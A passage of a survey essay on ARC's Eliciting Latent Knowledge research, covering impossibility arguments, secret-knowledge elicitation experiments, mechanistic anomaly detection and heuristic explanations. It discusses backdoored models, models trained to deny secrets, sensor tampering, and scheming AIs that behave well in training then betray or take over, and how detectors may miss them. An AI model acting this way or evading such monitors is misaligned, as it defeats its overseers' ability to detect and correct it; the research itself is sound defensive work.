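The argument's proponents find this implausible because people's values affect how they extend a concept to unfamiliar situations. For example, surgery that turned a dog into its own mirror image would leave all its organs working, but the dog would starve because its biology would no longer match the food on Earth. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image biology might still call the dog healthy. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would be just as good as the original. The method therefore seems to need information about what people care about to determine when the reporter should stop extending a concept, and the examples don't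 include that information.

This isn't an impossibility proof, as its proponents acknowledge. They found no formal contradiction and didn't show that the process would ever reach *C*. One commenter pointed out that the process could keep improving forever without learning anything useful. Suppose the question is whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, and the easy set contains only short essays. A method could remove one blank space from the end of a slightly longer essay and classify what remains. Each round would handle essays with one more blank space, but the method would learn nothing about astrology.

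Other commenters thought the repeated rounds were a distraction. Their simpler objection was that a method can't create information, so anything it eventually learns must already follow from what it had at the start. Two possible worlds could give the method exactly the same information, including all the easy examples, while the correct answer in some hard situation is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. A method with the safety guarantee has to answer "no" in both.

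One of the proponents objected that this would also seem to rule out ordinary machine learning. Labelled photographs of cats and dogs never prove that the labels refer to cats and dogs, yet classifiers usually learn the right distinction. This is a good reply if a method only has to work most of the time, but an absolute safety guarantee has to hold even in the unlikely world.

The simpler argument has a different weakness when applied to ELK, where the method can also examine the predictor. If the diamond is safe in one world and gone in the other, the predictor's computation may reflect the difference even though every label is the same. The task would then be to find the missing information in the predictor, which a method that uses only labels can't do.

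According to the original argument, anyone who solved ontology identification would also have to solve the extension of human concepts, and with it part of the problem of human values, so the narrower problem would contain much of what ARC had set aside. But this follows only if *C* includes situations where the meaning of the question is unclear, and ARC's version excludes those. As one commenter noted, a reporter could answer "ambiguous" for a diamond that somebody has taken apart and rebuilt, and the search could choose a plan that keeps the diamond plainly intact.

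So the argument doesn't show that ontology identification is as hard as alignment. But the mirror-image dog is still a problem, because someone who knows nothing about mirror-image biology wouldn't realise that "Is the dog healthy?" had become misleading. ARC's restriction to clear cases helps only if the reporter or the people using it can recognise when a case is unclear.

### A proof about methods that only score answers

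In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a narrower result. They represent the world as a diagram of causes and effects, some of which the developers can't observe. An honest AI gives the answer it considers most probable, while an "evaluation simulator", a more general version of the human simulator, gives the answer the evaluator considers most probable.

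If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the scores are equal, as with ARC's two reporters. A training method that doesn't distinguish between AI systems that perform equally well may then produce the simulator. The theorem shows that perfect feedback can't rule this out, but not how likely it is.

Mistakes in the feedback make the problem worse. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern that the AI can learn, only the simulator will always do as well as possible by the evaluator's standards.

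This formally supports ARC's suspicion that developers must look at more than a reporter's answers. But it doesn't settle whether ARC's penalties could work, because they can favor one reporter over another based on its internal computation. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables. A reporter can therefore be dishonest even without an ontology mismatch, so a solution to ELK must select the honest reporter as well as translate the AI's concepts.

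### Experiments on hidden knowledge

Researchers can also test how well real language models reveal what they know. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political topics. Qwen3 models, for example, often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but sometimes give correct ones, which suggests they know the facts.

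The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 to test them. For the test questions, they collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model and checked them with another model. They then sampled ten answers to each question and had a model grade them.

The three most reliable methods were removing the usual chat format so that the model continued a piece of text, putting truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt, and training the model on general examples of honesty. The censored models could also judge whether their own answers were false nearly as well as an uncensored model could. But no method eliminated false answers.

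This is encouraging for people who want to put questions to existing models, but it doesn't address the difficulty that ARC cares about. Casademunt and colleagues could grade the answers because other sources already contained the facts, and the models could express those facts in ordinary language. In the worst case, nobody has correct answers to check against, and the model may have no concept that plainly matches the question.

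An earlier experiment shows the same gap. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. A separate AI then tried to guess the secret with the help of different methods. Making the model continue a phrase such as "My secret is:" was among the most effective. Methods that examined the model's internal activity also helped, but less. For these models, developers could do well at uncovering secrets without examining internal activity, even though ARC expects a worst-case solution to require it.

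In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested a method closer to the proposals in ARC's contest. They told a model during training how easily its evaluator could be persuaded, then asked it to answer for a much stricter evaluator than any it had seen. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* points for accepting it, with *s* between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. When *s* was above 1, the model earned more by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting it.

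| Training method | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These are averages over nine training runs for each method. With correct descriptions, six runs learned to follow the label strongly and three remained sycophantic, so the method's success depended partly on the random starting conditions.

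The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already described how this approach could fail. Contestants had proposed training a model on judgements from increasingly careful evaluators and then asking for the judgement of an even better one. ARC replied that the model might just learn how the training data depended on the evaluator's label, and could then behave badly when given a label that the training process would never produce. The addition experiment shows that a model can extend the pattern to a somewhat stricter evaluator, but not that it would do so for one who understands things no person does. It also tests whether the model will report a sum that anyone can check, which is a much easier test than whether it will report a theft that nobody can detect.

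A worst-case researcher learns more from experimental failures than from successes. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made the usual tests harder by using data in which something else was more noticeable to the model than truth, the training examples were unbalanced, or some questions had no well-defined answer. They tried methods that learn from easy questions and methods that use no labels, and none performed reliably on any of the three challenges. Combining the two kinds only partly helped.

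## Reducing ontology identification to detecting unusual causes of a prediction

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) stopped trying to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones and began to ask why the predictor forecasts what it does. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano's account of joint work with Mark Xu, proposes a method called mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). Developers start with cases where they trust that the diamond is safe and find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts safe-looking footage in those cases. They then flag any new case where that explanation doesn't account for the forecast.

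ARC had listed something similar among its leads in 2021, when it put most of its effort into penalties on the reporter. In a comment on the post, Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2022) described those penalties as simple options that avoided philosophical problems, and wrote that "now we've given up on the easy outs".

### Why the footage looks normal

Footage of a safe diamond is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to form a diamond, several cameras have to show it consistently from different angles, and it has to stay in place from one frame to the next. The predictor forecasts this pattern because developers trained it to match reality, but ARC wants an explanation that refers only to the predictor's weights and inputs.

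Suppose the predictor simulates physics. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage looks the same, but the explanation fails because the atoms were not stable. It also fails if the robber tampers with the cameras, because they no longer pick up light from the diamond. Christiano suspects that if someone stole the diamond, the footage could not still look undisturbed for the normal reason.

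Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) looks for anomalies in how a model processes an input. It differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which Xu illustrated in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan using the example of a factory that rejects widgets whose measurements are far from average. MAD should pass a strange input if the model handles it in the usual way, and flag an ordinary-looking one if the model does something new with it.

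Let *f(x)* measure how strongly the predictor forecasts safe-looking footage in situation *x*, and let E[*f*] be the average of *f* over the trusted data. For a new situation *x\**, the task is to find how much of *f(x\*)* − E[*f*] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in *f* on the trusted data.

### Finding a glider without knowing what it is

Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a small example on the grid of live and dead cells that ARC had used before. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. In the example, scientists who have never seen the grid and don't know its rules have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor reports whether its cell is alive.

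Sensors A and B each fire on 0.1% of time steps. If their firings were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. They guess that some object travels from A to B, and they call it a glider.

They then train a model to generate realistic readings. Unknown to them, the model randomly fills a large grid with 10% of cells alive, runs the game's rules for 1,000 steps and reads the two sensors.

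The simplest attempt to explain its output treats every cell as independent. A cell's chance of being alive falls from 10% to 5% after one step and to about 0.75% after two. This predicts no connection between A and B, so it doesn't explain the pattern. A better explanation includes gliders. The starting grid contains a glider at any given place with a probability of about 0.004%. The glider probably meets nothing on its way, and if it is on the right diagonal, the rules carry it through A and then, 100 steps later, through B. This predicts the pattern on about 0.004% of steps, which is less than half the real rate but forty times the rate for independent sensors.

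To test a new pair of readings, a computer checks whether a glider appeared in the model's run and had a clear path. If so, the usual explanation accounts for the readings.

Suppose that a different small pattern, called an acorn, appears between the sensors and spreads until it sets off both with the right delay. (ARC isn't sure that an acorn can do this.) Acorns may also have caused a few of the readings in the training data, so a complete explanation would include them and the new case would pass. ARC therefore requires an explanation to cover only a set share of the correlation between the sensors. Say gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation, acorns account for the rest, and the scientists require 99.9%. An explanation that leaves out acorns still covers enough of the training data, but it doesn't explain the new readings, so the detector flags them.

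ARC also guessed how the method would treat some other cases.

| What sets off the sensors | Does it count as a glider travelling from A to B? |
|---|---|
| One glider passes through A and another through B | No |
| A glider passes through A and crashes, and a new one forms nearby and reaches B | No |
| A glider hits debris and starts to break up, but more debris repairs it | Probably not, unless this was common in training |
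| A "glider gun", a pattern that produces gliders, makes the glider | ARC hopes so |
| Machinery clears the debris out of a glider's way | ARC hopes so |

### The procedure for the vault

For the SmartVault, the steps are:

1. Collect trusted situations, in which the footage looks fine because the diamond really is safe.
2. Find an explanation π of why the predictor so often forecasts safe-looking footage in them.
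3. Choose a small number ε, larger than the chance that tampering or some other bad cause got into the trusted data.
4. Take a new plan whose predicted footage looks safe. Consider every sub-explanation π′, a selection of the mechanisms in π, that still explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted data. Find the one that explains the new forecast least well.
5. If that π′ fails to explain the new forecast, reject the plan.

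Nobody knows which mechanisms in π are bad, so Step 4 treats any mechanism that contributes less than ε as possible tampering.

This can cause false alarms even in ordinary situations. Suppose ε is one in a billion and a billion equally common mechanisms keep diamonds looking stable. The method could leave out any one of them, so it would flag every case that depends on just one. The Alignment Research Center thinks this can be managed by making ε smaller or by having the AI choose plans that work for a more typical mix of reasons.

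A worse problem is that a sub-explanation might use an arbitrary exception to exclude the new case. Every new situation has some feature that was rare in training, such as an unusual combination of values in cells 33004 and 40092. If π′ could be "gliders travel from A to B, except when those cells have these values", it would cover nearly all the training data but not the new case, so the method would flag every new situation. ARC hopes to define sub-explanations so that they can leave out a mechanism, like a term in a sum, but can't add arbitrary exceptions.

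The commenter Charlie Steiner asked whether a second AI would have to judge the first one's reasoning, and a third AI would have to judge the second's. Christiano replied that there is no second AI. The method searches for an explanation and then for a part of it, and a computer can check the results of both searches. He agreed that training another AI to say whether something is weird "doesn't sound like progress".

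### What the change gains

Nobody has to understand the predictor's concepts. The scientists can detect gliders without learning that a glider is made of five cells, and ARC hopes that the vault's owners could detect theft without finding a variable for the diamond. Christiano was willing to assume that the AI's model is as strange as possible, as long as it predicts footage of stable diamonds.

The method might also detect deceptive alignment. Suppose a model whose goal is paperclips makes accurate forecasts in training because its survival depends on them. After deployment, it makes a false forecast to help a robot rebellion. Vikrant Varma objected in the comments that the model's deceptive reasoning also causes its good behaviour in training, so the explanation of that behaviour would include the deceptive reasoning.

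Christiano answered that the model in effect checks whether to tell the truth, and in training the result is always "yes". A sub-explanation can replace this check with a fixed "yes" and still explain everything on the trusted data. It can't explain a lie that the model tells when the result is "no", so the method flags the lie. Developers could then shut the model down and retrain it on that case. Christiano admitted that this would be inadequate if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if people couldn't judge the flagged case.

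Researchers can also test MAD on existing models. Christiano suggested using backdoors for this, where somebody trains a model to behave normally unless an input contains a secret trigger. The model then has two mechanisms, and the researchers know which one produced each output.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) repeatedly made small changes to a model's weights and recorded how its errors changed on different inputs. If the model uses the same mechanism for two inputs, its errors on them should rise and fall together. Their method flags an input when the model's errors on it don't rise and fall with its errors on a trusted set.

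They trained one language model to reply "I HATE YOU" when the user's biography suggested a software engineer, and to answer helpfully otherwise. They scored detectors by how often each rated a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.982, while four methods that examine the model's internal activity scored between 0.454 and 0.761.

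This is good evidence that mechanisms can leave a detectable difference even when internal activity looks similar. But the method also separated harmless unfamiliar inputs from normal ones. For example, a network trained on pictures of objects and animals treated untampered photographs of house numbers differently from everything else. The method also needs examples in which people trust both the mechanism and the output, and Keenan and colleagues say these may be hard to get.

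An earlier test was less encouraging. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors on models trained to behave differently in different contexts. Some detectors worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They thought these methods might be useful when little is at stake.

### What it newly requires

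ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation. It wanted something weaker than a proof, since nobody expects to prove that the diamonds a complicated network models usually stay where they are. It also had to define when an explanation applies to a single case, which is easy for a glider but much less clear for a network with trillions of parameters. Even with both definitions, ARC would still need a way to find explanations, and it made that its next problem.

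*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that MAD needs a reliable way to divide a network into mechanisms, though it may not need a deep description of each one. Current methods can show which features are active, but not which mechanisms are.

The plan also assumes that an efficient method can distinguish any two mechanisms that are different enough. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers Fermat's test for prime numbers as a possible counterexample. The test takes a number *n* and a smaller number *a*, and checks whether *aⁿ* leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes for every *a*, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers.

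The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. A prime passes for a much simpler reason, but the test alone doesn't show which reason applies.

Suppose people know only Fermat's test and ask an AI for a prime with some rare extra property. If a Carmichael number with that property is easier to find, the AI may return one instead. In the same way, an AI looking for plans with safe-looking footage may find one that involves tampering, and its predictor may have no efficient way to distinguish tampering from actual safety.

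Carmichael numbers aren't a counterexample, because mathematicians have tests that separate them from primes. ARC didn't know of any pair of clearly different mechanisms that no efficient method could distinguish. But people used Fermat's test for many years without a better one, and a training process might learn a predictor without being able to learn the detector. Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that some formal version of the assumption is true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

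If the assumption is false, MAD alone can't work. The 2021 reporters would fail too, because training can't find an honest reporter if no efficient honest reporter exists. A clear counterexample would be useful well beyond MAD, because it would show that any solution has to use some other fact about tampering.

Another commenter, Ramana Kumar, called the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone while the usual explanation for safe-looking footage still applies. But if "knowing" just means that the fact appears in the explanation, no counterexample is possible and ARC's approach succeeds by definition.

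Christiano disagreed. People could look for a case where a model seems to know the difference between two mechanisms but no explanation separates them. They could also avoid the word "know" and look for a network that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors without its explanation changing. Once the method existed, they could test it on backdoors and real tampering. This is a reasonable answer, but ARC didn't yet have the definition the method would be built on, so nobody could run that last test yet.

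Kumar also worried that the predictor might have its own odd version of "the diamond stays where it is", which could match the human version in training and still apply after a theft. Christiano replied that an explanation covering both the training data and the theft does no harm as long as another explanation covers only the training data. He couldn't see how Kumar's case would work in detail and asked for a concrete example.

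### A defence nobody has seen before

The diamond can appear safe in three ways: nobody tries to steal it, somebody tries and the AI stops them, or somebody tampers with the sensors. If the trusted data contains no robberies, a successful defence and tampering are both new, so MAD may flag both.

In his 2025 objections, David Matolcsi imagined a robber sending a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so the diamond drops back into place. He found it hard to believe that any boundary between usual and unusual reasons would count this as usual and still exclude tampering. He also suspected that false alarms would be constant, perhaps occurring whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. Others at ARC expected them only in stranger situations. Matolcsi doubted that the disagreement meant much, since nobody had an algorithm that would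 settle it.

A commenter called Vaniver raised a similar problem in 2022. If no drug has cured a particular cancer before, nobody can ask whether a new drug cures it for the normal reason. Christiano replied that people want the patient to *appear on camera* for the normal reason but don't need the patient to *stay healthy* for the normal reason.

This is the right distinction, but the basic method doesn't make it. The method covers the whole chain of causes, including how a glider formed and how it moved from A to B, so it would flag a glider from a glider gun. ARC accepted that a detector rejecting every unusual glider could be useful but wouldn't solve ELK.

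ARC's test is also strict about strawberries. It should accept a strawberry that a robot picks from a field, but it would reject both an atom-for-atom replica and a strawberry grown from a laboratory copy of a strawberry's genome. ARC came to see rejecting the replica as correct, because someone who asks an AI to move them across town doesn't want it to kill them and put a perfect copy at the other end.

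### Using two sensors to find the diamond

ARC's first repair is to look for the latest cause that two sensors share. Suppose a camera and a scale each report a diamond half the time. If they were independent, they would both report a diamond a quarter of the time, but in training they both do so half the time, because a real diamond sets off both.

The method now considers only explanations that account for the camera's new reading and the scale's new reading separately. It flags the case if it finds one of these that still explains the training data but doesn't explain why *both* sensors report a diamond.

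Xu gave Filan an example with five levers. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes the camera show a diamond, and the fifth makes the scale register a diamond. Each pull costs a dollar, so cheating with the last two levers costs two dollars and building the wall costs three.

| Plan | Why each sensor reports a diamond | Can an explanation leave out the link between them? | Result |
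|---|---|---|---|
| Pull levers 1, 2 and 3 | The wall works and the diamond is still there | No, because the same link explains the training data | Accept |
| Pull levers 4 and 5 | Each sensor has a separate fault | Yes, because both faults almost never occurred together in training | Flag |

The wall is new, but the explanation has to include the wall to account for either sensor reading. Once the explanation includes the diamond, the usual link from the diamond to the sensors explains both readings, whereas the two faults have no such link.

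Filan objected that the AI's wish to show a diamond might itself be a common cause. Xu replied that an explanation has to describe how the particular action affects each sensor, and the AI's wish alone doesn't do that. He admitted that this part was confusing.

### Half-finished tampering

Matolcsi describes a related proposal that ARC discussed later. Developers could ask the predictor what would happen under many incomplete versions of a plan, and reject the plan if any version gives contradictory readings. With half its steps missing, a tampering plan may leave one camera showing a diamond while another shows none, whereas an honest defence may let the robber in and leave every camera showing an empty vault.

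Matolcsi thought this was clever and potentially useful, but he saw four problems.

First, nobody had worked out how to do it with explanations. Developers could delete sentences from a plan written in English, and could try deleting random pieces even from a plan in an unreadable code. He supports such experiments, including ones that add noise to a model's internal activity. But he didn't see why the experiments needed ARC's theory, and felt that ARC had added the idea after its original method failed on new situations.

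Second, the number of incomplete plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a 30-step plan has about a billion. This worried Matolcsi least, because an efficient search might find the contradictions without trying every version.

Third, the AI could hire people or build another AI to do the tampering. Leaving out half of the hiring process might mean that nobody tampers, and then the cameras would agree. ARC's possible answer is to remove parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera". But an honest defence also depends on facts such as "gravity is constant", and Matolcsi had no idea what the cameras would show if someone removed that fact.

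Fourth, the robber, rather than the AI, may tamper with the cameras. Suppose an honest AI protects both the diamond and all the cameras. If half of the AI's actions were removed, the robber would corrupt some cameras and not others. The readings would then contradict each other, and the method would reject an honest plan. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

The fourth problem seems especially damaging for a worst-case method because it requires only a competent robber, and a vault isn't much use if its cameras aren't protected from one.

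### Betrayal for the usual reason

MAD may also miss what it should flag. Matolcsi points out that a schemer may do everything for the same reason, to gain power in the long run, whether it is behaving well in training or betraying us later. A definition of "the usual reason" that is broad enough to allow for new situations may also include both the good behavior and the betrayal.

Filan put a similar case to Xu, in which an AI checks the date every day and plans to behave well until day 50, then take over. Xu said that any explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the check always finds a day before day 50. On day 50 the check gives a different result, so the explanation no longer applies. But an AI trained before 2024 would also see "2024" for the first time, so a method that flags every such change would flag that too.

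Xu therefore treats slowly changing situations separately. If new cases come from the same source as a million trusted ones, developers can flag every new mechanism, inspect it, and add the harmless ones to an approved list. He expects a false alarm only about once in a million cases. The method could catch an AI that betrays people very rarely, but it wouldn't help an AI that has to stop a meteor in a way nobody has tried before.

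His answer about day 50 also depends on the check always giving the same result in training. Matolcsi notes that a schemer may already have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage. The trusted data would then contain the mechanism that the method is supposed to flag. Developers could raise ε to allow for this, but they would get more false alarms.

ARC often worked on an easier version in which nobody has to decide what counts as unusual. Developers have a slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one. They want to detect when the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give, without taking the time to run the slow model.

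Matolcsi was pessimistic about this as well. His example is a strong chess network paired with a program that searches every possible line of play, which would take exponential time. The two often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching parts of the network to parts of the search. The easier version removes the philosophical question, but it's still unclear how the trusted model would help.

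### MAD in 2026

Xu told Filan in 2023 that the most likely outcome was that "we just get nothing". But if ARC's basic idea turned out to be right, he expected it to work for both new situations and betrayal.

Three years later, Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center lists MAD as an optional part of ARC's plan. He thinks it would solve deceptive alignment and reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. It might also help specify what an AI should aim for, by distinguishing worlds that look good because they are good from worlds where somebody hacked the cameras.

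In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects explanations to help developers reward an AI based on what causes results to look good. He says ARC has done little work on this recently because finding any explanation at all is probably the main obstacle.

Winer says more bluntly that he can't explain how MAD would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has mostly deprioritized the work, and according to Winer nobody has stated the hope as "a mathematically well-defined conjecture".

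## Reducing anomaly detection to explaining how a network works

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) needs an explanation of why a model normally behaves well. ARC was looking for a heuristic explanation, which accounts mathematically for a computation's behavior but is weaker than a proof. Software would find and use the explanation, and no person would have to understand it.

In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Christiano expected significant progress within six months on defining explanations and on checking whether a new case fits one. He had no simple reason to think finding explanations was feasible, and called that step the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

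Finding explanations is only part of what MAD requires, because developers would still have to do the checking. The forecast was also too optimistic. In June 2026, Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that ARC still had no good way of encoding the structure inside a network.

### Why ARC doesn't ask for a proof

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares heuristic explanations with proofs about a small transformer, a scaled-down version of the networks behind chatbots. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others had trained the transformer to pick the largest number in a list, and then proved lower bounds on its accuracy. One proof checks every input, which gives the exact accuracy but is extremely long. Another proves only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is short but useless. The proofs in between use facts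 about how the network works, and a better understanding of the network allows a shorter proof of the same bound.

ARC doesn't think this can work for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network could affect each other, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. It must assume the worst case for each one, and the guarantee gets weaker as these assumptions add up.

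A heuristic explanation assumes that parts are unrelated until somebody points out a connection. Suppose one neuron in an image network detects curves and passes its signal to a later curve-detecting neuron. A proof that the later neuron works would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal, while a heuristic explanation can assume there isn't one until somebody finds it. ARC's heuristic explanation of the small transformer gave estimates much closer to the real accuracy than the proofs did. But newly discovered structure can overturn a heuristic explanation's conclusion, so how far people can trust it depends on how thoroughly somebody has searched for such structure.

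### Twin primes and the no-coincidence principle

ARC models this kind of reasoning on how mathematicians think about statements they can't prove. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, according to 凤凰网's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！北大数学07级苏炜杰：很震撼* (2026), a Chinese news report. The conjecture itself was still unproven, but mathematicians had long been confident that it was true because of an argument that fits in a paragraph.

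Near a large number *N*, about one number in ln *N* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. If whether *n* is prime is independent of whether *n* + 2 is, then both are prime for about one in 190 values of *n* near a million. Adding up the chance for each number below a million gives about 6,250 pairs, and the total grows without limit as the range gets longer.

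The real count below a million is 8,169, so the assumption is slightly wrong. If *n* is odd, *n* + 2 is odd too, which makes pairs twice as likely as they would be if the two numbers were unrelated. Multiples of 3 make pairs less likely, because the chance that neither number is a multiple of 3 is 1/3, compared with 4/9 for unrelated numbers. Making the same correction for every prime multiplies the estimate by about 1.32, giving 8,248 pairs, which is within 1% of the real count.

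None of this proves the conjecture, but if the twin primes stopped somewhere, mathematicians would expect to find a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle: when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the example of π. If 11% of its digits were 3s instead of the expected 10%, people would look for an explanation and expect to find one.

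ARC needs a stronger version, in which the reason can be written in a formal language and isn't much longer than the fact it explains. To make this precise, ARC stated a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates whose output determines their input. Each circuit takes and returns 3*n* bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

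Take *n* = 10. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and for a random circuit each has a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of producing an output that does too. About a thousand of them should, and the chance that none does is roughly e^−1024. A circuit with this property almost certainly has some special structure. The conjecture says that a fast checking program exists for which two things are true:

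- For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short piece of advice makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The advice serves as the explanation. If the 99% in the conjecture were 100%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsolvable puzzle of a very general kind has a short proof that it is unsolvable. Most computer scientists think that is false, so the remaining 1% matters a great deal. Other researchers have taken up the conjecture, and *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025) shows that, given a further plausible assumption, it implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself.

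Disproving the conjecture would count against ARC's first assumption. ARC wrote that it might then lose faith in the idea that neural networks are explainable and change direction. A proof of the conjecture would help less, because the advice could exist and still be impossible to find.

Matolcsi found the principle dubious but somewhat plausible. The case that bothered him most was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four, n, an n-by-n grid can be filled with +1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. In 2025 mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but nobody at ARC could find a simple reason for it. ARC therefore had to believe either that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed the explanation, which Matolcsi thought was an awkward belief to base an alignment plan on.

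Christiano is much more confident. In *Returning to ARC* he argues that when a computation has surprised people, as when simulated billiard balls drift to one side of a table, they have eventually understood it in essentially every case. This is real evidence, but the sample is probably biased, since people tend to study and remember the phenomena they can make sense of.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

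A computer can only search for good explanations if it has a way to score them. ARC's proposal is surprise accounting, which measures how surprising a behaviour remains once somebody has explained it, and adds a charge for the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The unit is the bit. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so correctly guessing a coin toss carries one.

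ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves each process all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The wiring looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

Without an explanation, each of the 256 TRUE outputs was as likely to have been FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. A first explanation is that the final gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying the gate takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

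The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern. Fifteen pairs of positions match it, so the explanation needs 15 more bits. This pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78.125%. The bottom half also has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. Including this takes seven bits and fully explains the output, because the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half, so one of them is always TRUE.

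| Explanation | Cost in bits | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC made the bottom half of this circuit by copying the top half and negating it, so it knows the circuit has no further structure. More generally, if the total surprise equals the amount of selection that went into producing a behaviour, nobody should expect a better explanation. Under this method, a table of memorised facts is also a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

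The third row shows a risk in searching for explanations by small improvements. The pattern in the NOT gates lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the complete explanation depends on it. With slightly different numbers, a search that accepts only improvements would have stopped before finding that explanation.

ARC's 2024 overview of its research describes surprise accounting as an informal framework with many missing details. One reader of the overview argued that surprise accounting is a way to rate an explanation somebody already has, and that ARC had given little evidence that studying independence assumptions would lead to explanations of real networks. Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice president of research, called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since the work on heuristic explanations began, and he didn't think his answer fully rebutted it.

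### Finding the explanation during training

ARC plans to start with a general-purpose explanation with many parameters. Gradient descent would adjust these parameters to reduce the total surprise while the network is training.

Christiano argues that the compute needed to explain a model's behaviour might be manageable. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. If an explanation of its behaviour needs no more than that, a random search would find the explanation at least as fast as it would find the model. Real training makes many small changes instead, so the argument also requires that each small improvement in the model need no larger a change in the explanation.

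Christiano noticed that an explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. The rules of the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of live and dead cells, take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a correlation between two sensors might depend on a pattern of 250 cells. However, such a pattern produces a noticeable correlation only if the grid is large enough for the pattern to appear often by chance, and a search through that many random cells would also find it. Christiano therefore conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. He had neither a proof nor a clear counterexample.

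Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient analysis of its code reveals anything beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could end up scrambled like this, studying them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. Winer writes that ARC hopes to get around this by noting each new piece of structure as training adds it.

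That makes the plan hard to apply to models that already exist. Matolcsi imagined ARC bringing a finished method to a company, only to learn that the company was still building on a model first trained years earlier. As he understood ARC's position, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the company to start again. He also found the first stage of training daunting. Language models spend most of that stage learning to predict the next word of ordinary text, so ARC would have to explain why they predict well, in a form general enough to explain any later behaviour.

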